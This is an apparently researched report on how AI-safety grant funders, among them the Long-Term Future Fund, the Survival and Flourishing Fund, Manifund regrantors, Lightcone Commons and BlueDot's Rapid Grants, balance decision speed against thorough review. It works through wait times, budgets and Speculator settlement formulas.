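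The fund did get some of the extra time. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that Linchuan Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time, working mainly on the LTFF. In the 11 months from May 2023, the fund received 825 applications, or 75 a month, and accepted 159 of them (19.3%). The load should have eased, but a smaller share of applications were easy to dismiss, with managers rejecting about 19% on a first read, compared with a quarter in the previous period.

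### Rounds again

In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would try funding rounds again. It hoped to reset its funding bar after a year in which money became scarcer, show donors more clearly what their gifts achieved, and give applicants dates they could rely on. Applications for the first round were due by 15 February 2025. The fund planned to give decisions by 31 March and make most payments by the end of April.

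The fund promised to reply to everyone already waiting before 1 February, but it would tell most of the promising applicants that it was moving them into the round. Someone who applied in November expecting a rolling decision might therefore wait until the end of March.

Urgent applicants could use a fast track, but it had a much higher bar. That was sensible, since otherwise everyone would have a reason to call their project urgent. In a mirror of the Long-Term Future Fund's (2024) announcement that preserves comment dates, a reader reported on 14 February, the day before the deadline, that the application link led to an error page, and asked whether there was another way to apply through the fast track.

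The last answers were promised within 44 days of the deadline, compared with 26 days in the 2021 calendar. People who missed the deadline had no date for the next one. On 14 February, one of the fund's managers wrote in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) that it would probably come "sometime next quarter".

The fund appears never to have said whether it met the dates for the February round. The closest evidence available is its public database, where Manifund counted only 20 LTFF grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, after 100 to 200 a year until 2024. That doesn't look like a busy round followed by prompt payment. But EA Funds adds grants to the database late, and some grantees ask to be left out, so we can't tell from the count how many applicants got a decision by 31 March.

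There also doesn't seem to have been a second round that spring. EA Funds paused grantmaking in June and July 2025 because it was leaving its old legal host, Effective Ventures, and joining the Centre for Effective Altruism. It expected the merger to make it more robust and reliable (*EA Funds and CEA are merging*). The notice, *EA Funds grantmaking pause*, appeared on 5 May and gave people four days to apply. The fund would not begin processing applications that arrived after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who applied on 10 May faced a wait of at least 83 days.

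When grantmaking resumed, EA Funds prioritised registered US and UK charities, for what it called operational reasons, and asked individuals, whom the LTFF had specialised in funding, to allow extra time. EA Funds still described its grants on the same web page as "usually granted within 21 days", the target it had set four years earlier.

### Why the fund closed

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's departing lead gave several reasons for closing the fund, but slow replies were not among them. Other funders now ran large programmes for the kinds of work that the LTFF had once supported almost alone. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons. The unusual grants they liked best, including many to individuals, created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

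The same post defends part-time grantmaking. It argues that people who only read applications lose touch with research and with what it takes to build an organisation, and so find it hard to back good but unfashionable ideas. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the sort of work they funded. The lead did accept that dedicated staff help a great deal in processing large numbers of small grants.

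The main difficulty with Bergal's remedies is that the best judges of a technical proposal are often busy researchers, who answer late. How much their judgement matters depends on the application. A request for six months' salary to pursue an unfamiliar theory may need an expert, but a request for $5,000 of computing time from someone with a good record mostly needs someone available to review it.

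The closure meant another change of system for existing applicants. The LTFF passed their applications to the first round of Lightcone Commons if they had agreed to share them. It also continued to consider live applications for funding from part of its remaining money. Some people who had applied to an always-open fund were therefore considered in a round with recommendations due in late October.

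### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds gave the LTFF's successor a new name, the Transformative AI Fund, because the LTFF's reputation was tied to its former managers. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. At the launch, EA Funds was also recruiting a full-time associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. That search had closed by 1 November, but Manifund still counted only one full-time staff member at the fund.

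EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists $10,000 to $150,000 as the usual grant size. Grants above $300,000 will be rare, and the fund doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It wants new projects that nobody has thought to ask for, and argues that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens.

One full-time person is easier to hold to a deadline than nine part-time people, but doesn't have more hours. If the new fund received as many applications as the LTFF did in 2023–24, about 17 a week, Lundin would have a little over two hours for each, even with no time spent on hiring, fundraising or a second role as a recommender for Lightcone Commons. EA Funds hasn't published how many applications the new fund gets.

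The new fund could run out of money first. Its seed funding of roughly $1 million would pay for about 27 grants at the LTFF's average size in 2022 and early 2023, which was about $37,000. At the LTFF's later application volume and success rate, the fund would make that many grants in less than two months. EA Funds is trying to raise much more.

EA Funds was right not to advertise a speed at the launch, given what had happened to the 21-day target. It later estimated six to eight weeks, and even six weeks equals the 42-day limit it set in 2021 for its slowest cases.

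The fund's first quarterly report should show how long applicants have waited, but it does not seem to have come out by early December. The public database listed no grants from the new fund as of 1 November, but EA Funds had not yet added third-quarter grants from any of its funds, so the missing entries are weak evidence about how many grants the new fund has made.

The Future of Life Institute has also warned applicants of delays, as the Transformative AI Fund does on its application form. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes applications all year from people who make videos and other media about AI safety. In September 2026 it told them that reviews were taking longer than normal.

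### The GTR AI Safety Fund

The newest sizeable always-open fund is the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched it on 14 September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. That is €7 million to €17 million a year, which could match or exceed the $9.1 million the LTFF granted in its busiest year. The fund is open to individuals and young organisations anywhere, and covers subjects from cybersecurity to international agreements on AI.

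GTR applicants send a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. The fund aims to give a first reply within 21 days, which may be a decision or an invitation to a call. Applicants invited to a call don't yet know when the decision will come. EA Funds had a more demanding target in 2021, when it aimed to finish evaluating most applications within 21 days.

A first reply within three weeks is still useful. People with no chance find out early and can apply elsewhere, and the fund can save its longer conversations for the rest. A small team also has some hope of meeting this target as applications increase, since a first read takes much less time than a full evaluation. However, the queue may move to the next stage, with applicants getting a prompt invitation and then waiting weeks for the call or the decision.

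When Manifund described the fund seven weeks after its launch, it listed four people, including Beckers and an adviser. The fund had not yet published its usual grant size or any measured reply times.

Some funders limit the number of applications by restricting who can apply. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to train AI models, has put $5 million into a fund with no deadline, but it accepts applications only from people in the US and UK and pays only their institutions. GTR has no such restrictions, but it has said that it may set occasional deadlines for particular funding windows. This would let it handle some subjects in batches while keeping the general form open.

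## How do regranting and recommender platforms combine quick money with full review?

Asya Bergal's most drastic suggestion for the Long-Term Future Fund was to split it into regrantors who would each decide alone. The Future Fund, a foundation created by FTX's founders, had used regrantors in 2022 alongside an open call for applications. In the forum thread *will ftx fund publish results from their first round*, its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, wrote that the fund had received about 1,700 applications and that staff were still working on about 30 of the more complicated ones. Regrantors could reduce the number of applications staff had to read, because someone who already knows a project and its team can approve a grant without first reading an application. The programme ended when FTX collapsed that November.

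Later platforms still let one person approve a grant. Two of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, add a slower review by a group. An applicant may get early money from one person, and the group later decides how much the project should receive in total. The group's decision also affects how much the person who gave the early money can give away next time.

### Public proposals on Manifund

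Manifund started its regranting programme in 2023. Applicants post a proposal that anyone can read and donate to. A regrantor who likes it can fund all or part of it without asking a committee, and Manifund handles the payment. In 2026, up to 1 November, Manifund moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of roughly $42,000. Single grants went up to $500,000.

Many regrants are far below that maximum. In Manifund's lists of regrantors' largest recent grants, amounts between $10,000 and $25,000 are common, and two regrantors' largest grants were $50 and $100.

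Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, or about $154,000 each, according to Manifund (2026). That was a third of the $6 million that moved through the platform that year, because other donors and funds also use it. One is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang founded to fill urgent gaps. The fund made 28 grants worth $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026. It has no application form, but Manifund suggests that people seeking its money post a proposal on the platform. A single public proposal can therefore reach several people who can fund it.

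Having many possible backers greatly improves an applicant's chances. If each of 13 regrantors independently had a one-in-ten chance of funding a proposal, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. The true figure must be lower, since regrantors share many tastes and don't all read everything. But a donor might want a second look at some point, because a project that 12 regrantors have turned down can still get money from the thirteenth.

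Regrantors can also act before anyone applies. In 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker came across Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness. Long had research projects nearly ready to start but wasn't sure whether to ask for the desk and AI model access they required. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. An always-open fund could have made the same grant, but only if Long had applied.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker knows only some of the good projects. It also thinks giving more people budgets is easier than hiring and managing staff. With another $2 million, it would start 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each and give more to those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Manifund made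 this case while raising money for the programme and mostly chose examples of regrants that had turned out well.

### One-week decisions at the Falcon Fund

The Falcon Fund, an example of this design, aims to decide on proposals in about a week and has no application deadline. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, launched the $500,000 fund on 24 April 2026 and renewed its call for proposals on 29 September. Most grants are meant to be between $25,000 and $150,000.

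By the time of the renewed call, 158 days after the launch, Abramovitch had made five grants totalling $140,000. The average of $28,000 was near the bottom of the intended range. On 1 November the fund's page showed 17 proposals, about one every 11 days since the launch. The Long-Term Future Fund had to deal with about 21 applications a week in early 2023. One person could plausibly answer Falcon's applicants within a week, but that target would be much harder to meet if the renewed call attracted many more applications.

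Manifund does not appear to have published how long applicants to the Falcon Fund, or to its regrantors in general, have waited. A published average might leave out the longest waits, because regrantors choose what to back and a proposal that none of them likes may get no reply. Conventional funds send unsuccessful applicants a rejection.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grants since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-process, short for "simulation process", each recommender writes a *marginal value function* for each project, which describes how much good the next dollar would do given how much the project already has. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, allocating money according to each one's priorities. The recommenders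 and funders can rerun the simulation to see what would happen if the funders trusted different people with their money.

Here is an invented example with two recommenders, A and B. Each has $100,000 and allocates it in slices of $50,000. The numbers show how much good each thinks a dollar would do:

| Project | A, first $50,000 | A, next $50,000 | B, first $50,000 | B, next $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
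| X | 10 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

A goes first and gives X $50,000. B also liked X best but doesn't think another $50,000 would do much there, so B gives $50,000 to Z. A then gives Y $50,000, and B gives Z another $50,000. X and Y end up with $50,000 each and Z with $100,000.

Z gets the most money even though A thought it almost worthless. If the recommenders had averaged their scores and spent the same $200,000 on the best slices, X would have received $100,000, and Y and Z $50,000 each. In the S-process, as in regranting, a project can therefore do well with one strong supporter, but that supporter has first seen the competing applications and usually heard what the other recommenders think of them.

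### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April. It published its recommendations 161 days later, on 30 September, within the month it had promised. It expected to pay grantees before the end of the year. Someone who applied on the deadline would therefore wait between 161 and 253 days for the money, and earlier applicants would wait longer.

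The fund recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, an average of about $549,000 each. Tallinn was to provide $34.10 million. The other $29.03 million was to come from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money also supports Coefficient Giving. The total was more than double the top of the fund's estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, the same number as in the example. The fund divided them into a main track and two smaller ones, for work on freedom and on fairness. It had expected the Freedom Track to give $2 million to $4 million, but that track gave $31.22 million, more than twice the Main Track's $13.49 million. Recommenders in every track could evaluate every eligible application, so applicants who had flagged the wrong track could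 still benefit. The fund attributes another $10.40 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which presumably averages the real recommenders' valuations. If so, it would favour projects with broad support, like X in the example.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, described how the round strained recommenders in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Even after a first filter, they had more than 200 applications, too many for anyone to keep track of at once. Mowshowitz spent more than the expected 30 hours and still felt short of time, partly because the rules required every recommender to return to every application several times. The fund says it requires only a skim of each eligible application, so even its "full review" doesn't mean that all twelve people study every proposal.

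A recommender's support wasn't always enough to secure a grant, either. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, had declined to forward some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. Its head, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the company had also caused confusion, delayed decisions and provoked a backlash from some recommenders. The company now consults a panel of nine outside organisations when people disagree about whether a grant would do more good than harm, and it consulted them on 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026. It says the panel's opinions are not binding and that it was wrong to say earlier that the panel could veto grants.

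The fund says a full round takes six to eight months. If it has one main deadline a year, someone who becomes ready to apply at a random time waits six months on average for the deadline and another five for the recommendations. Few new projects could survive an eleven-month wait without other money.

### Early money through a Speculation Grant

The fund addresses this problem with Speculation Grants. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve early grants from their own budget, typically $400,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) puts the combined budget at about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. Tallinn provides the money.

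A Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, so at best an applicant could have it in about five weeks. But the fund sets no time limit. Someone who applied on 1 February 2026 could have been awarded a Speculation Grant as early as 8 February or as late as 6 May, the last day a Speculator could qualify an application for the main round. The fund does not appear to have published how long these grants take in practice.

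Everyone fills in the full application, which serves as both the request for an early Speculation Grant and the entry for the next round. The fund says, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." Applicants save no paperwork by seeking early money because the group needs the full application to judge the grant afterwards.

A Speculation Grant also guarantees that recommenders will consider the application. Recommenders can add other applications themselves but rarely do. The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached evaluation, most of them because a Speculator had backed them, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting early money. Likewise, the round's apparent success rate of more than half, with 115 grants recommended from just over 200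 applications, leaves out everyone whom no Speculator chose.

The fund subtracts a Speculation Grant from what the round later recommends. If a group has received $50,000 and the round recommends $200,000, the group gets another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. The grant therefore gets money to a group sooner and guarantees it a minimum, but doesn't increase the group's total if the round recommends at least that much.

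The later review also cannot undo an early payment. On 3 October 2026 the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable, but it had already paid him a Speculation Grant.

### Settling a Speculator's account

After each round, the fund adjusts every Speculator's budget according to how highly the recommenders valued that person's grants. The budget is only an entry in a spreadsheet, and the Speculator never receives the money personally.

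In the fund's example, a Speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the fictional Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders judge how much that $50,000 was worth, counting the best dollar anyone granted in the round as $1. If Alice is also a recommender, the calculation leaves out her opinions. The other recommenders value the grant at $33,000.

Tallinn then chooses how much to put back into Speculators' budgets overall. In the example it is three times the combined value of all their grants, so the Beta grant settles at 3 × $33,000, or $99,000:

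**new budget = $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000**

Alice has gained $49,000 of budget by making a grant that the recommenders valued at 66 cents on the dollar. With the same multiplier of three, other verdicts would have had these results:

| Value the recommenders put on the $50,000 grant | Settlement | Alice's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (the maximum) | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
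| $16,667 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $165,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $150,000 |

Alice breaks even if the recommenders think each dollar of the grant did a third as much good as the best-spent dollar in the round. That threshold depends heavily on the multiplier Tallinn chooses. With a multiplier of one, the $33,000 grant would have left Alice with a budget of $183,000, and even a perfect grant would only have restored it to $200,000. If Tallinn instead fixed the total dollar amount returned to Speculators, they would compete for shares of it, and one person's excellent grants would reduce what everyone else got back.

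The formula rewards Speculators for predicting what the next recommenders will like. That should encourage careful choices and shift money towards people with good judgement, at least as the recommenders see it. It also gives Speculators a reason to avoid projects they believe in but expect the recommenders to misunderstand. The fund notes that Alice is free to spend the budget on such projects anyway, but Alice would then have less to give next time, while people who agreed with the recommenders would have more.

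The formula doesn't measure whether the early money made a difference. Suppose one $50,000 grant goes to a respected organisation that would have received $500,000 in September anyway, and another keeps an unknown team from giving up in June. If the recommenders value the respected organisation's first $50,000 more highly than the unknown team's, that grant earns Alice more budget, even though the organisation may not have needed the money early.

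The formula probably also favours small grants, because it counts the first dollars that the recommenders would give a project, and those are usually the most valuable. So Alice would tend to earn more by giving $10,000 to each of five good projects than by giving $50,000 to one. This suits a scheme in which even a small grant gets an application into the round.

Settlement also affects when Speculators want to make grants. A grant that Alice made in April 2026 could settle after the September recommendations, but one from late May would have to wait for the following round, probably for more than a year. Until the grant settled, Alice couldn't use that part of the budget elsewhere. Speculators can also wait up to two weeks after the deadline to compare all the applicants. Both are reasons to make grants near the deadline, so people who apply just after one probably have the worst chance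 of quick money. The fund advises applicants to submit early, but early applicants still need a Speculator willing to tie up part of a budget for months.

### A shorter form at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design the Speculation Grants software, built Lightcone Commons on the S-process but dropped several of its rules. Applicants don't need early money from anyone to enter a round. Recommenders can limit themselves to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings.

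The application has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* estimates that this takes a few minutes, which is probably true for someone who can paste in an existing proposal. Applicants can edit after submitting, so they can keep their application up to date while they wait.

Some people don't have to submit a new application, because the platform imported recent ones from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and emailed the applicants so that they could update them. This gives unfunded applications another chance. In a round that closed in July, grantmaking.ai, an initiative within Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 had a reviewer's support but received no money.

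Smaller funds can use the same route. Anyone who applies through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* also enters the standard round. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction, ran its first round by email and funded eight of more than 100 applicants. It moved to the platform for its second round.

Staff read each application as it arrives, give it up to five stars and check it with Pangram, software that detects AI-written text. Recommenders then choose which applications to study. This should solve the problem Mowshowitz described, but an application may get no more than the staff's first read. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a proposal that has received a Speculation Grant is at least guaranteed a skim from the recommenders. One reader of Habryka's announcement asked whether the staff's ratings would influence funding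 before recommenders had seen the applications. They could, because recommenders with hundreds of proposals are likely to start with the highest-rated ones.

Different platforms sometimes share judges. At least five of the fifteen recommenders Lightcone Commons had confirmed by 1 November, including Habryka and Mowshowitz, were on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of Speculators in 2025. Tallinn and Moskovitz are major funders of both.

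### Direct grants and shared bills

Lightcone Commons provides quick money through *direct grantors*, whom funders invite to make grants immediately from a budget. In the example in *Lightcone Commons*, a direct grantor gives a project $10,000. The first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back to the grantor's budget. If the round allocates $40,000, the project gets another $30,000. If it allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower, though Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the grant when a project narrowly missed getting funded.

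The basic rule is simpler than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's settlement. A direct grantor gets the cost back but makes no automatic profit from an excellent choice. Funders can reward good grantors by increasing their budgets, but no formula requires it. The direct grantor has less reason to look for projects that the recommenders will score highest, since any project that gets enough from the round repays the grant in full. Backing a project that the recommenders reject still carries a penalty.

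Direct grants were to be limited in the first round. In later rounds, Habryka aims for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. A team could then start work while the recommenders considered the rest of its budget. Meeting that goal depends on how much money funders are willing to give direct grantors before seeing any recommendations.

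In the main round, funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. Suppose one funder is giving away $2 million and would pay up to $100,000 for a project, while another is giving away $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder covers the last $50,000 alone. The first pays about $66,700 and the second about $83,300.

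This stops funders from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay, but it also creates a new delay, because all the other funders can respond when one changes a budget or a ranking. The round ends only when everyone has approved the result, although Habryka can remove a funder if they keep revisiting the same decisions.

Payment may also take longer than the month Habryka told applicants to expect, because funders have two months to send the money before the platform bars them from future rounds.

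### Two months or five?

When Habryka announced the platform in July 2026, a reader added the two-month review to the three months between rounds and concluded that people would wait two to five months, which the reader called slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka disagreed. He said that only the first round would close to new applications while staff got the platform running, that the average wait after that would be more like two months, and that direct grants would be much faster.

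The reader had understood the published schedule correctly. Under it, applicants waited three and a half months on average, and anyone who missed the August deadline could expect an answer around 23 January. Habryka's figure is right only if recommenders accept applications until much closer to the decision. Rounds are three months apart, so applicants wait an average of a month and a half for the next cutoff, and Habryka's figure leaves only about two weeks after that for review.

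The plan for the second round is much closer to Habryka's version. It is due to close in mid-December, with a cutoff three weeks earlier. If that means 15 December and 24 November, the wait looks like this for people who applied after the first deadline:

| Date of application | Wait under the July schedule | Wait under the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | 152 days | 113 days |
| 9 October | 106 days | 67 days |
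| 23 November | 61 days | 22 days |

Someone applying halfway between the two cutoffs would wait a little over two months, as Habryka said. But someone who just missed the first deadline would wait almost four months, unless a direct grantor funded them sooner. The shorter review also left recommenders little time for late applications, because their recommendations were due on 1 December, about a week after the cutoff.

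The first round took somewhat longer than planned. Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka had aimed to announce the recommendations 61 days later, on 23 October. The prediction-market company Manifold Markets announced a $275,000 grant from the round on 1 November, but the platform had not yet published anything. By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had posted a report on what the round had funded. The public results therefore came between 70 and 83 days after the deadline, about half the 161 days that the Survival and Flourishing Fund took. The platform also handled about $45 million by its own estimate, more than the $15 million to $25 million Habryka had expected in July.

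Lightcone Commons now wants monthly rounds. If it kept the three-week gap between the cutoff and the close, the average wait would still be about five weeks, well above the two to three weeks that Habryka hopes for.

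## How do fast-grant schemes decide within days?

Fast Grants, a scheme for COVID-19 research, made its first awards within 48 hours. OpenAI later used the name for its own scheme, and several AI safety funders have copied the short application form. The Fast Grants organisers explained how their scheme worked in more detail than most AI safety funders have explained theirs.

### The 2020 model

Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020, after learning that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. The scheme opened about ten days after they had the idea. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), their essay for the website of the venture capital firm a16z, describes an application form meant to take less than 30 minutes. Applicants had to run their own lab or research programme and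 already be working on COVID-19.

The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most, but got 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 overall. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on them. That comes to 400 to 800 hours in total, or about four to eight minutes per application. At least three people reviewed every application that won a grant, so many of the others probably got less time.

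The organisers looked for projects that one or two reviewers thought were well worth funding, even if the others disagreed. At the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful application, and a decision takes 200 to 600 days.

Fast Grants raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants. If it spent all of that money, the average grant was about $190,000. About 4% of applications succeeded. Grantees had to post their papers publicly and send a one-paragraph update each month. They could move the money to any other COVID-19 research.

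Later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to look at results from earlier work. In the first round, the organisers had help from the Mercatus Center, the research centre that hosted the scheme, which already had a system for making quick grants through another programme. The organisers also built their own software for assigning reviews and tracking scores.

The founders of Fast Grants admitted that they had put speed ahead of "perfection or fairness". They doubted that more time would have changed many of their decisions, but they didn't recommend a 48-hour turnaround for every funder.

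### Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI opened *Superalignment Fast Grants* on 14 December 2023, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to fund research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people safe and under control. The scheme offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a forum post about the launch, said that at least half the money came from Schmidt's side.

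OpenAI didn't require applicants to have experience in the field. It advised them to keep the main application short, and asked grantees for only a brief email each quarter and public results at the end.

OpenAI's fast-grant decisions were slower than the name suggests. The company promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, 18 February 2024 (Aschenbrenner, 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants*), so someone who applied on the first day could wait up to 94 days. If applications had arrived at a steady rate, the average wait would have been up to 61 days, about as long as the AI Security Institute planned to take for its Challenge Fund.

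OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, and there doesn't seem to have been a second round of fast grants. The company later gave money to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* notes that the project already had a working grant process and many proposals that experts had reviewed. A funder can give money away quickly by paying for proposals that someone else has already reviewed, but this doesn't shorten the wait for people who applied months earlier.

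### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka launched Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 with $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka expected the form to take one or two hours, and held weekly calls where people likely to procrastinate could fill it in.

Applicants would normally hear in 30 to 60 days, after about five evaluators had compared all the applications using the S-process. Those who needed an answer sooner could also opt into a "venture" track, with a promised response within 14 days. On that track, a single Speculator from the Survival and Flourishing Fund could approve a grant from their existing budget.

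About 600 people applied, and their standard requests totaled around $150 million, thirty times what Habryka had to give away. Before the round, he had warned that keeping the 14-day promise might mean rejecting a lot of people. He later said that everyone on the venture track had heard within two weeks whether they would get early money. But on 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, he told more than 200 people who had opted in that venture granting was over and that any grant would now come from the main round. Some of them may not have had a clear answer until then.

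The main round seems to have run only slightly late. Habryka had promised answers around the start of August and sent at least some of them on 8 August.

More money then arrived, and he reversed some of the rejections. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of grants, the first batch gave about $5.7 million to 68 projects. The second added about $4 million, partly as top-ups and partly for 27 projects that had received nothing in the first. Those 27 were more than a quarter of the 95 projects eventually funded. The grants totaled $9.62 million and ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, with a median of about $55,000.

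Lightspeed never ran a second round. Habryka said one of the main obstacles was funding the running costs, since the first round had taken about eight months of staff time. He also said a lawsuit from FTX had made it harder to distribute millions of dollars. He built on Lightspeed's software for *Lightcone Commons*.

### BlueDot's Rapid Grants

BlueDot Impact is now the main fast funder in AI safety. Its Rapid Grants programme was originally for people on its courses. The first 77 grants totalled just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and most went to participants and facilitators who needed computing power or access to AI models for technical research. BlueDot then widened the programme to cover events and other projects, and raised the maximum grant to $10,000. The maximum is now $20,000.

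Even with the higher maximum, applicants have to provide little more than a plan and a budget. By 23 November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million through 1,359 Rapid Grants.

Almost all of those grants were made in 2026. Manifund found only 27 BlueDot grants from before then, worth $12,012, so BlueDot has made about four Rapid Grants a day this year, counting weekends. The pace seems to be rising. Manifund's figures imply about 1,180 grants by 1 November, which would mean nearly 180 more in the next three weeks, or about eight a day. BlueDot sometimes revises its counts, so the increase may be smaller.

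BlueDot doesn't publish the number of applications, so we don't know the success rate. Nor do we know how long the slowest applicants wait.

Successful applicants then submit a claim, and BlueDot pays them a lump sum after any checks it needs. The acceptance email says when to expect payment, but BlueDot hasn't published an average time for this stage. A student who needs $500 of computing power for a project due next week may be accepted in time and still not have the money.

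### Larger grants from the same funder

BlueDot also has three programmes for larger grants. The figures below are from 23 November 2026, except the application and decision times for career grants (18 November) and the application time for Seed Grants (1 November).

| Programme | Grant size | Time to apply | Time to decision | Awarded so far | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 15 minutes | 5 days | $4.3 million, 1,359 grants | $3,200 |
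| Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | about 2 weeks | $5.3 million, 84 grants | $63,000 |
| Media Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | | about 4 weeks | $803,000, 11 grants | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | about 4 weeks | $1.5 million, 19 grants | $79,000 |

Career Transition Grants let people work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. On 1 November, Manifund recorded an average decision time of 12 days. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, staff first check that the applicant has chosen the right programme. If the application is promising, they may look at a work sample, ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a reference. They then interview selected applicants about any remaining doubts.

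These steps are much of what a conventional funder does for a grant of this size. BlueDot saves time by asking for more information only when it could change the decision, so a strong applicant with good public work might skip several of them.

On 4 September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career development and transition funding over to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient now refers those applicants to BlueDot's Rapid and Career Transition Grants. They will probably get a quicker answer, since Coefficient allows up to three months for decisions on its remaining field-building calls. But BlueDot generally doesn't fund master's degrees or PhDs, so the change is little help to people who want to go back to university.

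### A million dollars in a month

Anton Makiievskyi funded the grantmaking.ai round, the other large experiment of 2026. The team's April announcement, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), prioritized speed and offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The team argued that large funders often can't evaluate requests of that size cost-effectively, even though the money can support an independent researcher for several months.

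The round ran for about a month from launch to decisions. People who applied by 13 July were guaranteed priority review, and all decisions were due by 28 July. The reviewers were Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research consultancy Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch of the Falcon Fund. According to Manifund, which handled the payments, applicants didn't need a legal entity, and grantees promised only to post quarterly updates and report any other funding they received during the round.

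The team screened out 143 of the 581 applications, leaving 438. The three reviewers probably started reading these before 13 July, since they made decisions on a rolling basis. If they had waited until then and divided the applications equally, each would have had to read about ten a day.

The 33 successful applications, 5.7% of the total, received $30,303 on average. At that average, funding all 91 applications that reviewers had endorsed would have cost about $2.8 million.

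The team had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August, it said it had many ideas but would need time to settle its plans, and by 1 November it hadn't announced another round. The quick decisions in July therefore didn't help anyone who became ready to apply in August. BlueDot, by contrast, takes applications at any time.

### What makes the speed possible

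BlueDot's programmes suggest that small grants are easier to decide quickly. It decides Rapid Grants in five days and career grants, which are typically twenty times as large, in about two weeks. Even within Rapid Grants, when the maximum was $10,000, staff warned that they might want a call with anyone asking for more than $5,000. A long investigation might cost BlueDot more than it would lose if a $3,200 grant turned out badly.

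But fast decisions don't require a low ceiling on grant size. The average COVID-19 Fast Grant was about sixty times as large as the average Rapid Grant, and the first ones took two days. Seed Grants take twice as long as career grants, even though the two have the same size limits and equally long forms. BlueDot hasn't explained why, but one likely reason is that a new organisation is harder to judge than one person with a record of past work.

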